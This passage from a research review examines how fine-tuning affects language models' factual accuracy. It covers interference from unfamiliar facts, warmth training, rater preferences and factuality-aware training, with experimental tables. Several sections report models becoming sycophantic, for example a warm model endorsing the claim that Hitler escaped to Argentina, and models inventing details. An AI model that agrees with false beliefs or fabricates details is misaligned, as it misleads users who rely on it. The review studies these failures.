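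With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With a million random identifiers it fell by at most 4 points, although the model had learned all the new facts in both cases. The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two parts of an invented name with bits of an identifier. The results for 10,000 places of each kind were:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before tuning | Fall in accuracy on real places |
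|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Similarity here is the cosine between the base model's internal representations of the names. A value of 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old facts about similar things. If new facts simply took up limited storage space, a million identifiers should do as much damage as a million names. The same would be true if fine-tuning taught the model to invent answers indiscriminately, because the model knew nothing about either kind of place.

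The experiment provides strong evidence against the storage explanation but weaker evidence against guessing, because a random identifier is easy to recognise. A model could learn to make up countries for such identifiers and still rely on memory for ordinary names, much as the models of Kang and colleagues treated familiar and unfamiliar questions differently. The experiment also tested only facts that the model knew well, whereas a habit of guessing should appear mainly on facts it doesn't know.

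### How similar names could interfere

Kaplan and colleagues add a mathematical account that treats the model's knowledge as a table of associations between names and answers. One training step on an invented place j with answer a changes the score of any answer y for a real place h by

change = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ρ.

Here η is the learning rate and ρ is the overlap between the representations of the two places. The vector u_y represents answer y, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan. With ρ = 0.7, it rises 70% as much for Milan as for Bergadena. After enough such steps, "Greece" may score higher than "Italy" for Milan, and the model then gives the wrong country.

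The effects of many new facts on an old one partly cancel because the invented places are in different countries. The net effect grows with the square root of S, where S is the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap with the old fact. The model is likely to forget the old fact when the net effect is large compared with the right answer's lead over the next-best answer before fine-tuning.

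This formula predicts the order of the four rows in the table above, but it doesn't fit the experiment with a million identifiers if ρ is the measured similarity. S is at least 200,000 for a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, yet they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10 for the names. The similarity that matters for interference must be much lower than 0.45, perhaps because all inputs share some component that inflates the cosine. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative, and the experiments are more convincing than the formula.

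### Keeping the old answers in place

If forgetting is the problem, methods for preserving old knowledge should help. Kaplan and colleagues tried *self-distillation*. They trained the model for one pass on known facts so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained the model on both known and unknown facts, adding a penalty when its predictions moved away from the copy's.

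| Method | Accuracy on old facts | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

With self-distillation, the model learned nearly as many new facts and lost only about 2 points from its peak of 93%. Penalising changes to the weights helped much less. In a test with invented places, it was enough to preserve the relative probabilities of the 76 tokens that were most likely at each position according to the frozen copy. Preserving those of 76 random tokens had no effect. This fits the idea that the damage occurs when a wrong answer such as "Greece" becomes more probable than the right one.

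However, the success of self-distillation doesn't establish the cause. The frozen copy had trained only on facts it knew, so keeping the model close to that copy should also stop the model from learning to guess.

Tests that require an answer to every question give better evidence, because they rule out errors that come only from attempting more questions. Gekhman et al. and Kaplan et al. required an answer every time, so the drops in accuracy they found look more like forgetting. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of questions, which is consistent with forgetting, since a new fact about a town can interfere with an old fact about a company with a similar name.

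"Forgetting" here means only that the model no longer produces the answer. Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference might block recall without erasing the knowledge. If a little more training on unrelated facts restored the lost answers, that would show the knowledge was still there.

### From quiz questions to ordinary instructions

Helpfulness training uses varied requests with long answers and usually stops after a few passes over the data, so results from drilling a model 50 times on where obscure towns are may not apply to it. But a long answer can contain many facts that the model doesn't know. In LIMA, a small set of carefully written demonstrations, one answer cites a 2009 paper to support a claim about how cells migrate in the brain.

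In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B for three passes on human-written answers from LFRQA, a collection of long answers in seven fields, with and without LIMA added. For comparison, they used a method they call UNIT-cut to make a second version of the data for each model, removing the claims unfamiliar to that model.

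To find unfamiliar claims, Wu and colleagues looked at what the base model would have written in place of each word. Suppose an answer gives the population of Paris as 2 million. If the model puts 60% of its probability on figures that mean the same thing and 20% on figures that contradict it, its certainty at that word is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. They multiplied these values over the whole claim to get the model's certainty about it. They treated the least certain quarter of claims as unfamiliar and had a language model rewrite the answers without those claims.

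They then asked the tuned models to write about 500 people and 500 subjects without Wikipedia pages. Truthfulness is the share of claims that an automatic fact-checker marked as true. For informativeness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model trained on LIMA, with instructions to ignore whether the claims were true. The score is the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties. The results for biographies with the full LFRQA data were:

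| Model and training data | Truthfulness, original → cut | Informativeness, original → cut |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LFRQA | 50.2 → 70.5 | 15.6 → 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LFRQA and LIMA | 46.8 → 64.3 | 26.3 → 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LFRQA | 49.6 → 54.4 | 47.5 → 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LFRQA and LIMA | 44.6 → 49.9 | 36.3 → 44.7 |

Removing unfamiliar claims made Llama and Qwen more truthful in all 32 comparisons, which covered two kinds of subject and several dataset sizes. Llama's truthfulness rose by 2 to 21 points, but its informativeness fell by 6 to 18. Qwen's informativeness rose in 11 of its 16 comparisons, so gains in truthfulness don't always make a model less informative. The rewriting that removed the claims may have improved the prose enough to make up for the missing details.

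This is the best evidence here that the problem extends to realistic instruction data. It appeared after only three passes through the data, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found almost no harm at a similarly early stage. The difference may come from the task, since a quiz question determines which fact the model must supply, while a biography leaves open how much detail to include. A model can learn to add obscure details long before it has memorised the ones in its training data, so it could make more false claims without forgetting anything it knew.

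However, the comparison changes more than the familiarity of the claims. The cut answers contain fewer claims, and a language model has reworded many of them. An answer with no familiar claims becomes an apology, which teaches the model to abstain. Removing a random quarter of the claims would have been a neutral control. The threshold is also relative, so a quarter of the claims count as unfamiliar even for a model that knows them all.

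### Marking uncertain claims

Wu and colleagues' other method, UNIT-ref, avoids the loss of detail by keeping the original answers and adding a closing note that lists the claims the model is unsure about. The answers were not significantly more or less truthful or informative than those from ordinary fine-tuning, so the benefit depends entirely on whether the notes flag the right claims.

The notes mostly fail to identify false claims. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that the notes flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged. Random flagging would score 50%, and the tuned models scored between 50% and 55% when the training data included LFRQA. A model that flagged 30% of its false claims and 22% of its true ones would score 54%. The notes were better at identifying claims with a high uncertainty score, at 57% to 72%, but that score is a poor guide to truth. Even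 with the best possible threshold, it would reach only 57% to 66% on the same measure. A reader who checked only the flagged claims would miss many of the false ones.

### A smaller effect in ordinary instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues also tested realistic data, with a milder result. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, and checked its recall of 229 facts it had known well before. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.9% after three passes through the data, then fell to 79.5% after five. The tuned model therefore answered 11 more questions correctly than the base model after three passes and only six fewer after five, but the paper emphasises the fall of 7.4 points from the peak. Over the first four passes, the share of the model's answers that a judge preferred to reference answers rose from about 39% to 51%.

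Ordinary instruction data can first improve recall and then damage it, as in the quiz experiments, and the net loss may be too small to distinguish from chance. In response to the problem, Meta aligned the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 with what the model had learned in pretraining, according to Gekhman and colleagues.

### Adapters and answers from larger models

The fine-tuning method may matter as much as the data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-64 addition has about 3% as many adjustable numbers. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on several instruction datasets.

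They fed each tuned model's answer back into the base model, one token at a time, and measured how far the two models' predictions differed. With LoRA, the differences were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence, and most of the rest was what the base model would have written. Full fine-tuning changed predictions throughout the sentence. GPT-4 rated a model trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples higher on factuality and usefulness than one fully fine-tuned on 326,000. Because those two models differed in both tuning method and amount of data, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

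The quiz experiment of Kaplan and colleagues gives a fairer comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning, since both methods used the same 16,000 facts. LoRA ended with 83.4% accuracy on old facts, compared with 78.0% for full fine-tuning, and reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts by about a third. The LoRA model also learned about 95% of the new facts, so an adapter doesn't stop a model from learning new facts if training goes on long enough.

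Ghosh and colleagues also describe answers that start accurately but go on to include made-up details. They suspect that the models were imitating the long, detailed answers in their training data after running out of relevant facts to draw on. In their examples, a model trained on simplified answers did not make up these details. They argue that many wrong words come from similar training examples, and report that about 81% of the words on which the fully tuned model differed most from the base model also appear in the training data. That figure is weak evidence, because 52,000 answers contain most common words anyway.

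Many open models are fine-tuned on answers from larger models, which are a likely source of facts they do not know. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) reports that a small model made more errors on new questions when fine-tuned on a larger model's answers than when fine-tuned on its own. Similarly, in FLAME, fine-tuning on answers written with the help of retrieved documents made a model less factual.

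### Accepting false claims from users

Quiz experiments also leave out claims made by users. Han and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their tuned versions and found that the tuned versions were more likely to accept misinformation when it came from the user. This can happen even if the training data contains no unfamiliar facts, because a model that learns to follow instructions may also learn to rely on what the user supplies. Neither filtering the training facts nor self-distillation directly addresses this problem.

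## Fine-tuning experiments with a warm tone

Developers often want an assistant to sound friendly, and they train for tone with the same methods they use for helpfulness. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that training for warmth made models less accurate and more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, a habit called *sycophancy*. A reply from October 2026 attributes the drop in accuracy to the training conversations, which lowered accuracy even without a warm tone.

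### Five models trained to sound like a friend

Ibrahim and colleagues started with five instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' chats with ChatGPT, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the answers in the voice of a close, supportive friend while keeping all factual content. They then fine-tuned each model for two passes over the rewritten conversations.

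Each warm model and its original gave free-text answers to 500 questions from each of TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions), and to 125 questions about disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers. In some versions of the test, the user also mentioned an emotion or suggested a wrong answer.

| Questions | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
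| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |
| All four sets | 7.4 |
| All four, user expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| All four, user admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| All four, user states a false belief | 11.0 |
| All four, false belief and emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase in error rates as 10 to 30 percentage points. None of the average increases for plain questions reaches 10 points, so the range must describe particular models and conditions. Still, the original models made errors on only 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task, and the relative increase averaged 60%.

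In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and says they think he did. The original model replies that Hitler killed himself in Berlin. The warm model replies that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea. When users expressed a false belief, the warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. They already made about 7 points more when users expressed no belief, so only about a third of the gap comes from extra agreement with false beliefs.

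The warm models don't seem to have lost much knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, four of the five did about as well as before, and only Llama-3.1-8B got worse, by 8.6 points. Longer answers don't explain the extra errors either, since the warm models wrote shorter ones (734 characters on average, compared with 877). Adjusting for length lowered the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. It is harder to rule out that the warm models attempted more of the hard questions. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded refusals and admissions of ignorance, except on disinformation, so a model that attempted more of those questions would look less accurate.

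Grading only the answer can also miss invented details. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes a warm model's reply about the birthplace of Yves Saint Laurent. The reply correctly names Oran in Algeria, then adds as a "fun fact" that his family moved to France when he was six months old. He actually grew up in Oran and left for Paris in his late teens.

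### Cold answers as a control

To check whether fine-tuning on these conversations would increase errors regardless of tone, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on a cold version of them, with direct, concise and emotionally neutral answers. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the test conditions.

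This is good evidence that the style of the answers matters. The Oxford Internet Institute also claims it shows that warmth specifically is the cause, but a cold tone might itself improve accuracy. Suppose training on these conversations lowers accuracy by 4 points whatever the tone, and a cold tone raises it by 4. The cold model would then match the original, but 4 of the 7 points the warm model lost would still come from training on the conversations.

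Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth. One reason is that GPT-4o produced the cold answers by stripping down the warm ones, following a prompt that asked for concise messages focused on information. The researchers also had to use a lower learning rate when training the cold version of GPT-4o, which could have limited any loss of accuracy. They trained no cold version of Llama-3.1-8B, the only model whose MMLU score had fallen.

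### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing neutral control. They rebuilt the ShareGPT data at a larger scale (15,870 conversations) and made three versions. One kept ChatGPT's answers unchanged. For the warm version, they rewrote every answer using Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth prompt. In the adaptive version, the tone was direct for factual questions, firm for questionable claims, professional for topics such as medicine, and warm for personal troubles.

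The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model for one pass on each version of the training data, then tested them on 11 datasets. The table shows results for four of these datasets, scored from 0 to 1.

| Model and test | Original | Unchanged | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
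| Llama, MedQA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Llama, MASK honesty | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3, TruthfulQA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3, MedQA | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3, MASK honesty | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TruthfulQA | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TriviaQA | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
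| DeepSeek-R1, MedQA | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MASK honesty | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuning on unchanged conversations, the neutral control, lowered Llama's TruthfulQA score by 0.09 and its MASK score by 0.16. Across the three models, scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA fell by an average of 0.06 with both the unchanged and the warm answers, so the whole loss can't be attributed to warmth.

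The TriviaQA results are less clear-cut. The total change in score after warm training is the change from training on the unchanged conversations plus the effect of rewriting them in a warm tone. For Llama this is −0.02 − 0.04 = −0.06, and for Qwen3 it is −0.05 − 0.04 = −0.09, so the warm tone accounts for two thirds of Llama's loss and nearly half of Qwen3's. For DeepSeek-R1 it is −0.14 + 0.09 = −0.05, so the score fell less with the warm conversations than with the unchanged ones. With 500 questions, a difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance, though a difference of 0.09 is harder to explain that way. The test also requires an exact match, so some of the losses may only reflect wording.

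DeepSeek-R1 is unusual because it normally reasons at length before answering, while the ChatGPT answers in ShareGPT don't include such reasoning. Its score on school mathematics fell from 0.82 to 0.55 after training on the unchanged conversations. The training may have disrupted its reasoning. If so, the large loss on TriviaQA is weak evidence about ordinary assistants.

MASK is less relevant to unsupported statements than its name suggests. It tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe, such as when a user asks for a persuasive article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that writes the article scores badly, even though the user asked for it. The results also vary a great deal. For example, training on unchanged conversations doubled Qwen3's score.

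### Why ordinary conversations might do harm

Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the training data and the tests. ShareGPT consists of conversations with several turns, whereas the tests mostly consist of single questions. One of the warm answers in the preprint fits this explanation. The question was who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. Mistral-Small's answer contained an apology for an earlier mix-up, an assurance that the user was right, and the name John Swinney. There had been no earlier exchange, and the correct answer is Alex Salmond. The model seems to have imitated a reply from the middle of a conversation.

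The sampling may have encouraged this. Both teams sorted conversations into six types and drew equally from each. One type was refusals, which Ibrahim and colleagues identified by phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize". Refusals made up 8% of the data Shi and colleagues processed, so equal sampling doubled their share to a sixth. Some of these answers are probably apologies to a user who had objected to something, rather than refusals, and they could teach a model to back down. ChatGPT's answers may also contain facts that the smaller models don't know. Gekhman and colleagues found such facts harmful once a model had learned them. The control can't separate these possible causes.

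The size of the loss from training on unchanged conversations also can't be applied directly to the original study. Shi and colleagues used twice the learning rate, and their models processed about five times as many conversations, counting repeats. The same kind of data did little or no harm to the larger models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on cold answers.

### Fixed answers and free conversation

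The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they mostly test different things. The reply uses a two-choice version of TruthfulQA and a multiple-choice version of MedQA. Ibrahim and colleagues also found little damage on tests with a fixed answer format, such as MMLU, and most of the errors they report came from free-text answers. On 10 of the 11 datasets, the reply's scores for the original Llama match those from a prompt that asks for concise answers without emotional language. If the fine-tuned models received the same prompt, it would have discouraged the behaviour under study.

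One of the reply's medical tests, Medical-o1, does use free-text answers, and GPT-4o compares each final answer to a reference. Scores fell by 0.01, 0.12 and 0.10 after fine-tuning on the unchanged answers, and by 0.02, 0.14 and 0.10 after fine-tuning on the warm ones. Warmth added at most 0.02 to the drop, which supports the reply.

The reply has no comparable test of agreement with false beliefs. In its sycophancy questions, the user states a view and then asks for an opinion on philosophy, politics or language research, so agreement is not necessarily an error. The original Llama already sided with the user 96% of the time, which left almost no room for warmth to increase agreement.

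### Training closer to the tests

Shi and colleagues next fine-tuned the same models on 4,803 examples from ten datasets that resemble the test tasks. GPT-4o wrote the answers either in a warm tone throughout or in a tone suited to each dataset. After training on the warm answers, scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA fell by less than 0.01 on average, compared with 0.06 after the warm ShareGPT training.

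A warm tone therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy on short factual questions. The result is weaker evidence that data mismatch caused the earlier losses in accuracy, because the new dataset had no version with an unchanged tone and was less than a third the size of the old one, which gave the models less training in which to deteriorate. Training on a random 4,803 of the unchanged ShareGPT conversations would have shown how much the size mattered.

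Fine-tuning on the warm version lowered the MASK scores of all three models, from 0.50 to 0.27 for Llama, 0.31 to 0.22 for Qwen3 and 0.68 to 0.55 for DeepSeek-R1. The adaptive version led to higher scores than the warm one for every model, at 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62 respectively. Both versions used the same requests, so the difference must come from the answers. It could reflect content as well as tone, because GPT-4o wrote each set of answers separately and the adaptive set included firm replies to questionable claims.

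To test the effect of emotion, Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 questions. The additions lowered TriviaQA scores by 0.04 for the original Llama and 0.05 for the warm version, and by 0.04 for the original DeepSeek-R1 and 0.01 for the warm version. Warmth training therefore didn't make these models much more sensitive to emotion, at least for short answers. The original Llama's accuracy on Medical-o1 fell from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because it sometimes referred users to crisis services, which didn't answer their questions but also didn't involve unsupported statements about medicine.

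### Warmth from prompts and rewards

A warm system prompt involves no fine-tuning, so mismatched training data can't explain its effects. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses with such prompts than with fine-tuning. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the same style of prompt, its TruthfulQA score fell from 0.74 to 0.58 and its MedQA score from 0.55 to 0.43. These losses are among the largest in either paper and are evidence against the reply's claim that warmth isn't the root cause. But the prompt also raised Llama's mathematics score from 0.39 to 0.65, so it changed more than tone. It barely affected GPT-4o-mini's TruthfulQA score.

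When a different prompt told Llama to put accuracy first and be warm where appropriate, its TruthfulQA score rose to 0.80. However, in *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, a prompt that stressed facts reduced sycophancy in all eight models but made seven worse at giving users validation they deserved.

Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward empathy in Qwen2.5-7B. A judge model scored the answers, mainly for empathy, without checking them against a reference. The model's TriviaQA score fell from 0.35 to 0.29, while its TruthfulQA score stayed at 0.77. The experiment was a single run without a neutral control, so it can't show whether rewarding empathy or the training itself caused the drop.

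### Tone, data mismatch and false agreement

The papers show that fine-tuning on ordinary chat can lower the factual accuracy of small models as much as fine-tuning on warm chat does. Comparing a warm model only with its original therefore overstates the effect of warmth, possibly by a lot. Tone still has some effect. In larger models, fine-tuning on warm answers lowered accuracy more than fine-tuning on cold answers from the same conversations, and a warm prompt lowered one small model's accuracy even without training. The finding that warm models agree more with false beliefs has not been refuted, but it also lacks a neutral control.

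A decisive experiment would train small and large models, several times each, on the same conversations with four versions of the answers: unchanged, neutral, warm and cold. One language model should write the neutral, warm and cold versions at equal length, so that the rewriting doesn't differ between them. The tests should ask for free-text answers to prompts in which the user does or doesn't express sadness or a false belief, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. If models trained on neutral answers accepted false beliefs as often as those trained on warm ones, the cause would be the conversations rather than the warm tone.

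A further version of the experiment should train a model on answers that comfort users but correct their mistakes. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) built similar data to study harmful requests, pairing disagreeable users with warm, calming replies. If a model trained on warm corrections stayed accurate, the errors in other warm models would probably come from the habit of accommodating users, which often accompanies warmth in the training text. Developers could then keep the friendly wording.

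## What raters prefer and what training on their preferences does

The theory predicts that preference training will amplify whatever raters favour. How much this matters depends on how strongly raters favour traits such as agreement, detail and length, and on how much training increases those traits in models' responses.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether sycophancy originates in human ratings. They took about 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, in which crowdworkers had chosen the better answer. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed, for instance in truthfulness, style or agreement with the user's views, and a statistical model predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these labels. Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors,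 although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

Optimisation can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Suppose an agreeable answer wins 56% of the time against an otherwise equal one. Agreement then adds ln(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24 points of reward under the reward model's formula. If a model agrees with users 20% of the time before training, the optimal model with k = 2 in the earlier formula agrees 29% of the time. With k = 10, which corresponds to β = 0.1 in DPO, it agrees 74% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the change.

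A model that agrees with a false belief is usually making an unsupported statement, unlike one that agrees with an opinion. Sharma and colleagues found that both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of sycophancy.

### Doctors and lawyers as raters

Crowdworkers often can't check specialised claims, so experts might give better ratings. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 700 clinicians. The clinicians chose between two models' answers to a medical question without knowing which models had written them. They also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness, and a score of −1 or lower counted as a failure.

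The clinicians' favourite model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings and on accuracy in 18.4%, compared with 7.2% and 5.1% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. However, the models didn't answer the same questions, and some had to interpret many electrocardiograms, a task with very high failure rates. The ranking of models is therefore weak evidence of how clinicians choose. The correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is about −0.06 when calculated from the published scores for 12 models, but −0.61 in one of the paper's figures.

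Comparing two answers to the same question avoids this problem. In 5,164 such comparisons with accuracy scores, clinicians chose the less accurate answer only 2.1% of the time. They gave both answers the same accuracy score in another 36.9%. When the scores differed, they chose the more accurate answer about 97% of the time, much more often than the paper's title suggests. But the same clinician chose between the answers and scored them, so some may have scored an answer as more accurate because they liked it.

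In more than a third of the comparisons, the answers tied on accuracy, so something else decided the vote, and a model trained on these votes would learn from it. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (a pseudo-R² of 0.59 compared with 0.55). Elhassan and colleagues call these surface features, but completeness can be important in a medical answer.

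The clinicians also tended to prefer longer answers, although about 50% of long answers failed on accuracy, compared with 24% of short ones. Difficult cases probably call for longer answers, which would explain some of that difference. The corresponding failure rates for harmlessness, 50% and 23%, are also higher than any individual model's rate in the main results. At most, these figures suggest that length is a poor sign of accuracy.

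In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much length influences experts. Fifty-one practising lawyers made 1,530 comparisons between answers to 30 tasks, such as drafting arguments against a court brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was told to make each one excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers preferred the answer written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time.

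The better answers were also longer, so the researchers regenerated the lower-quality ones to be longer instead and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the better answers' advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps an excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If the estimate applied to all the comparisons, the better answer would win only about 45% of the time when it was shorter.

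Yang and colleagues point out that a preference for length isn't necessarily a bias, because good legal work often considers more exceptions and details. But the lawyers spent a median of less than two minutes on each comparison, so they had little time to check those details. The study's rubrics gave points for useful content and deducted them for hallucinations, irrelevant material and other faults. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the better answers earned more points for content, but deductions offset the gain. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' own rubric scores, so it isn't clear whether GPT-5.4 found real errors that the lawyers had missed.

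### Training on users' preferences

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's ratings and then brought some of the same people back to judge the results. The ratings came from 1,500 people who had rated answers from 21 models in 2023. The researchers used DPO on these ratings to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned. One version learned from everyone's preferences combined, and another also adapted to each individual.

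Two years after the first ratings, 530 of the participants talked to the original model, both versions, and a model given information about the participant in its prompt. They didn't know which model was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the version trained on the combined preferences 4.3 points above the original and the personalised version 5.8 points above it.

GPT-5.4 scored the conversations on four traits. The table shows how the two fine-tuned models differed from the other two, and how each trait related to participants' ratings with length and the other traits held constant.

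| Trait (scored 1–10) | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, concrete content | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Seeking a personal relationship | +0.63 | 1.11 |
| Taking clear positions | −0.11 | No clear effect |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of the rating increase associated with each change: 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These associations don't prove that the traits caused the higher ratings. Specific content is useful if it is true, but the main results don't measure factual accuracy, so they don't show whether the additional details were correct.

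Fine-tuning also lengthened the models' first replies, from an average of 306 characters for the original model to about 355. The increase is surprising because the researchers who collected the 2023 ratings had told the models to keep their answers under 50 words, partly to limit the influence of length. A preference for slightly longer answers within that limit may have caused it. The experiment had no neutral control, such as a model trained on the same pairs with the winners chosen at random, so some of the changes could come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the raters' preferences.

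### Human demonstrations and a reward for detail

Lin, Gao and colleagues, in *FLAME* (2024), measured factual accuracy across both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2 70B on 3,200 requests with answers written by people. They then had the fine-tuned model write several answers to each of about 20,000 other requests and score its own answers for how well they followed instructions. They used these scores to choose pairs for DPO.

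The researchers then asked for biographies of 183 people and checked them with FActScore, the claim-by-claim method of Min and colleagues.

| Training | Supported facts per biography | Unsupported facts per biography | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with example biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| Ordinary SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |
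| Factuality-aware SFT and DPO | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

Ordinary SFT doubled the number of unsupported facts, largely because the biographies became longer. The fine-tuned model gave 19 more facts per biography, and at the base model's error rate of 47%, about 9 of these would have been unsupported. That accounts for two thirds of the 13 additional unsupported facts, and a higher error rate accounts for the rest. By the same calculation, the greater number of facts explains about 80% of the increase in unsupported facts during DPO.

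The base model's prompt included five example biographies, while the tuned models' prompts included none. This weakens the comparison between base and tuned models, but not the comparison between ordinary and factuality-aware training.

Lin and colleagues attribute the loss of precision during SFT to facts in the human answers that are unfamiliar to the model. They tested this idea in a pilot study with Llama-2 7B. The base model's biographies had a precision of 39.1%, which rose to 55.4% when it could use retrieved documents. Fine-tuning the model on the more accurate biographies gave a precision of 35.7%, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on those it wrote without retrieval. The difference is small but in the direction they expected.

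DPO produced a much larger difference. When the researchers used the document-assisted biographies as preferred answers and the model's unaided ones as rejected answers, precision fell to 23.5%. When they instead paired more and less accurate answers from the model itself, it was 41.6%. A likely explanation is that the first method rewarded details the model could not supply accurately on its own. It may have learned to write as if it had consulted a document, though it had none to consult during the test.

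In the main experiment, ordinary DPO seems to have rewarded detail. Answers to factual requests grew from an average of 969 characters to 1,586, and an automatic judge preferred the new model's answers to its predecessor's 73% of the time on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Precision fell on some tests but rose from 38.6% to 41.6% on the factual requests in AlpacaEval, where the number of unsupported facts per answer also rose, from 29.0 to 34.6. On a third set of questions, precision fell slightly and the number of unsupported facts rose by one. So rewarding detail consistently added unsupported facts, even when a larger share of the answer was right.

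The factuality-aware version of supervised fine-tuning has a model sort requests into those that need facts, such as a question about the history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig on the moon. Training uses human answers for the requests that don't need facts and the base model's own answers for those that do. The base model writes each of these answers after seeing five similar requests with human answers. This teaches the model how to respond while introducing fewer facts it doesn't know.

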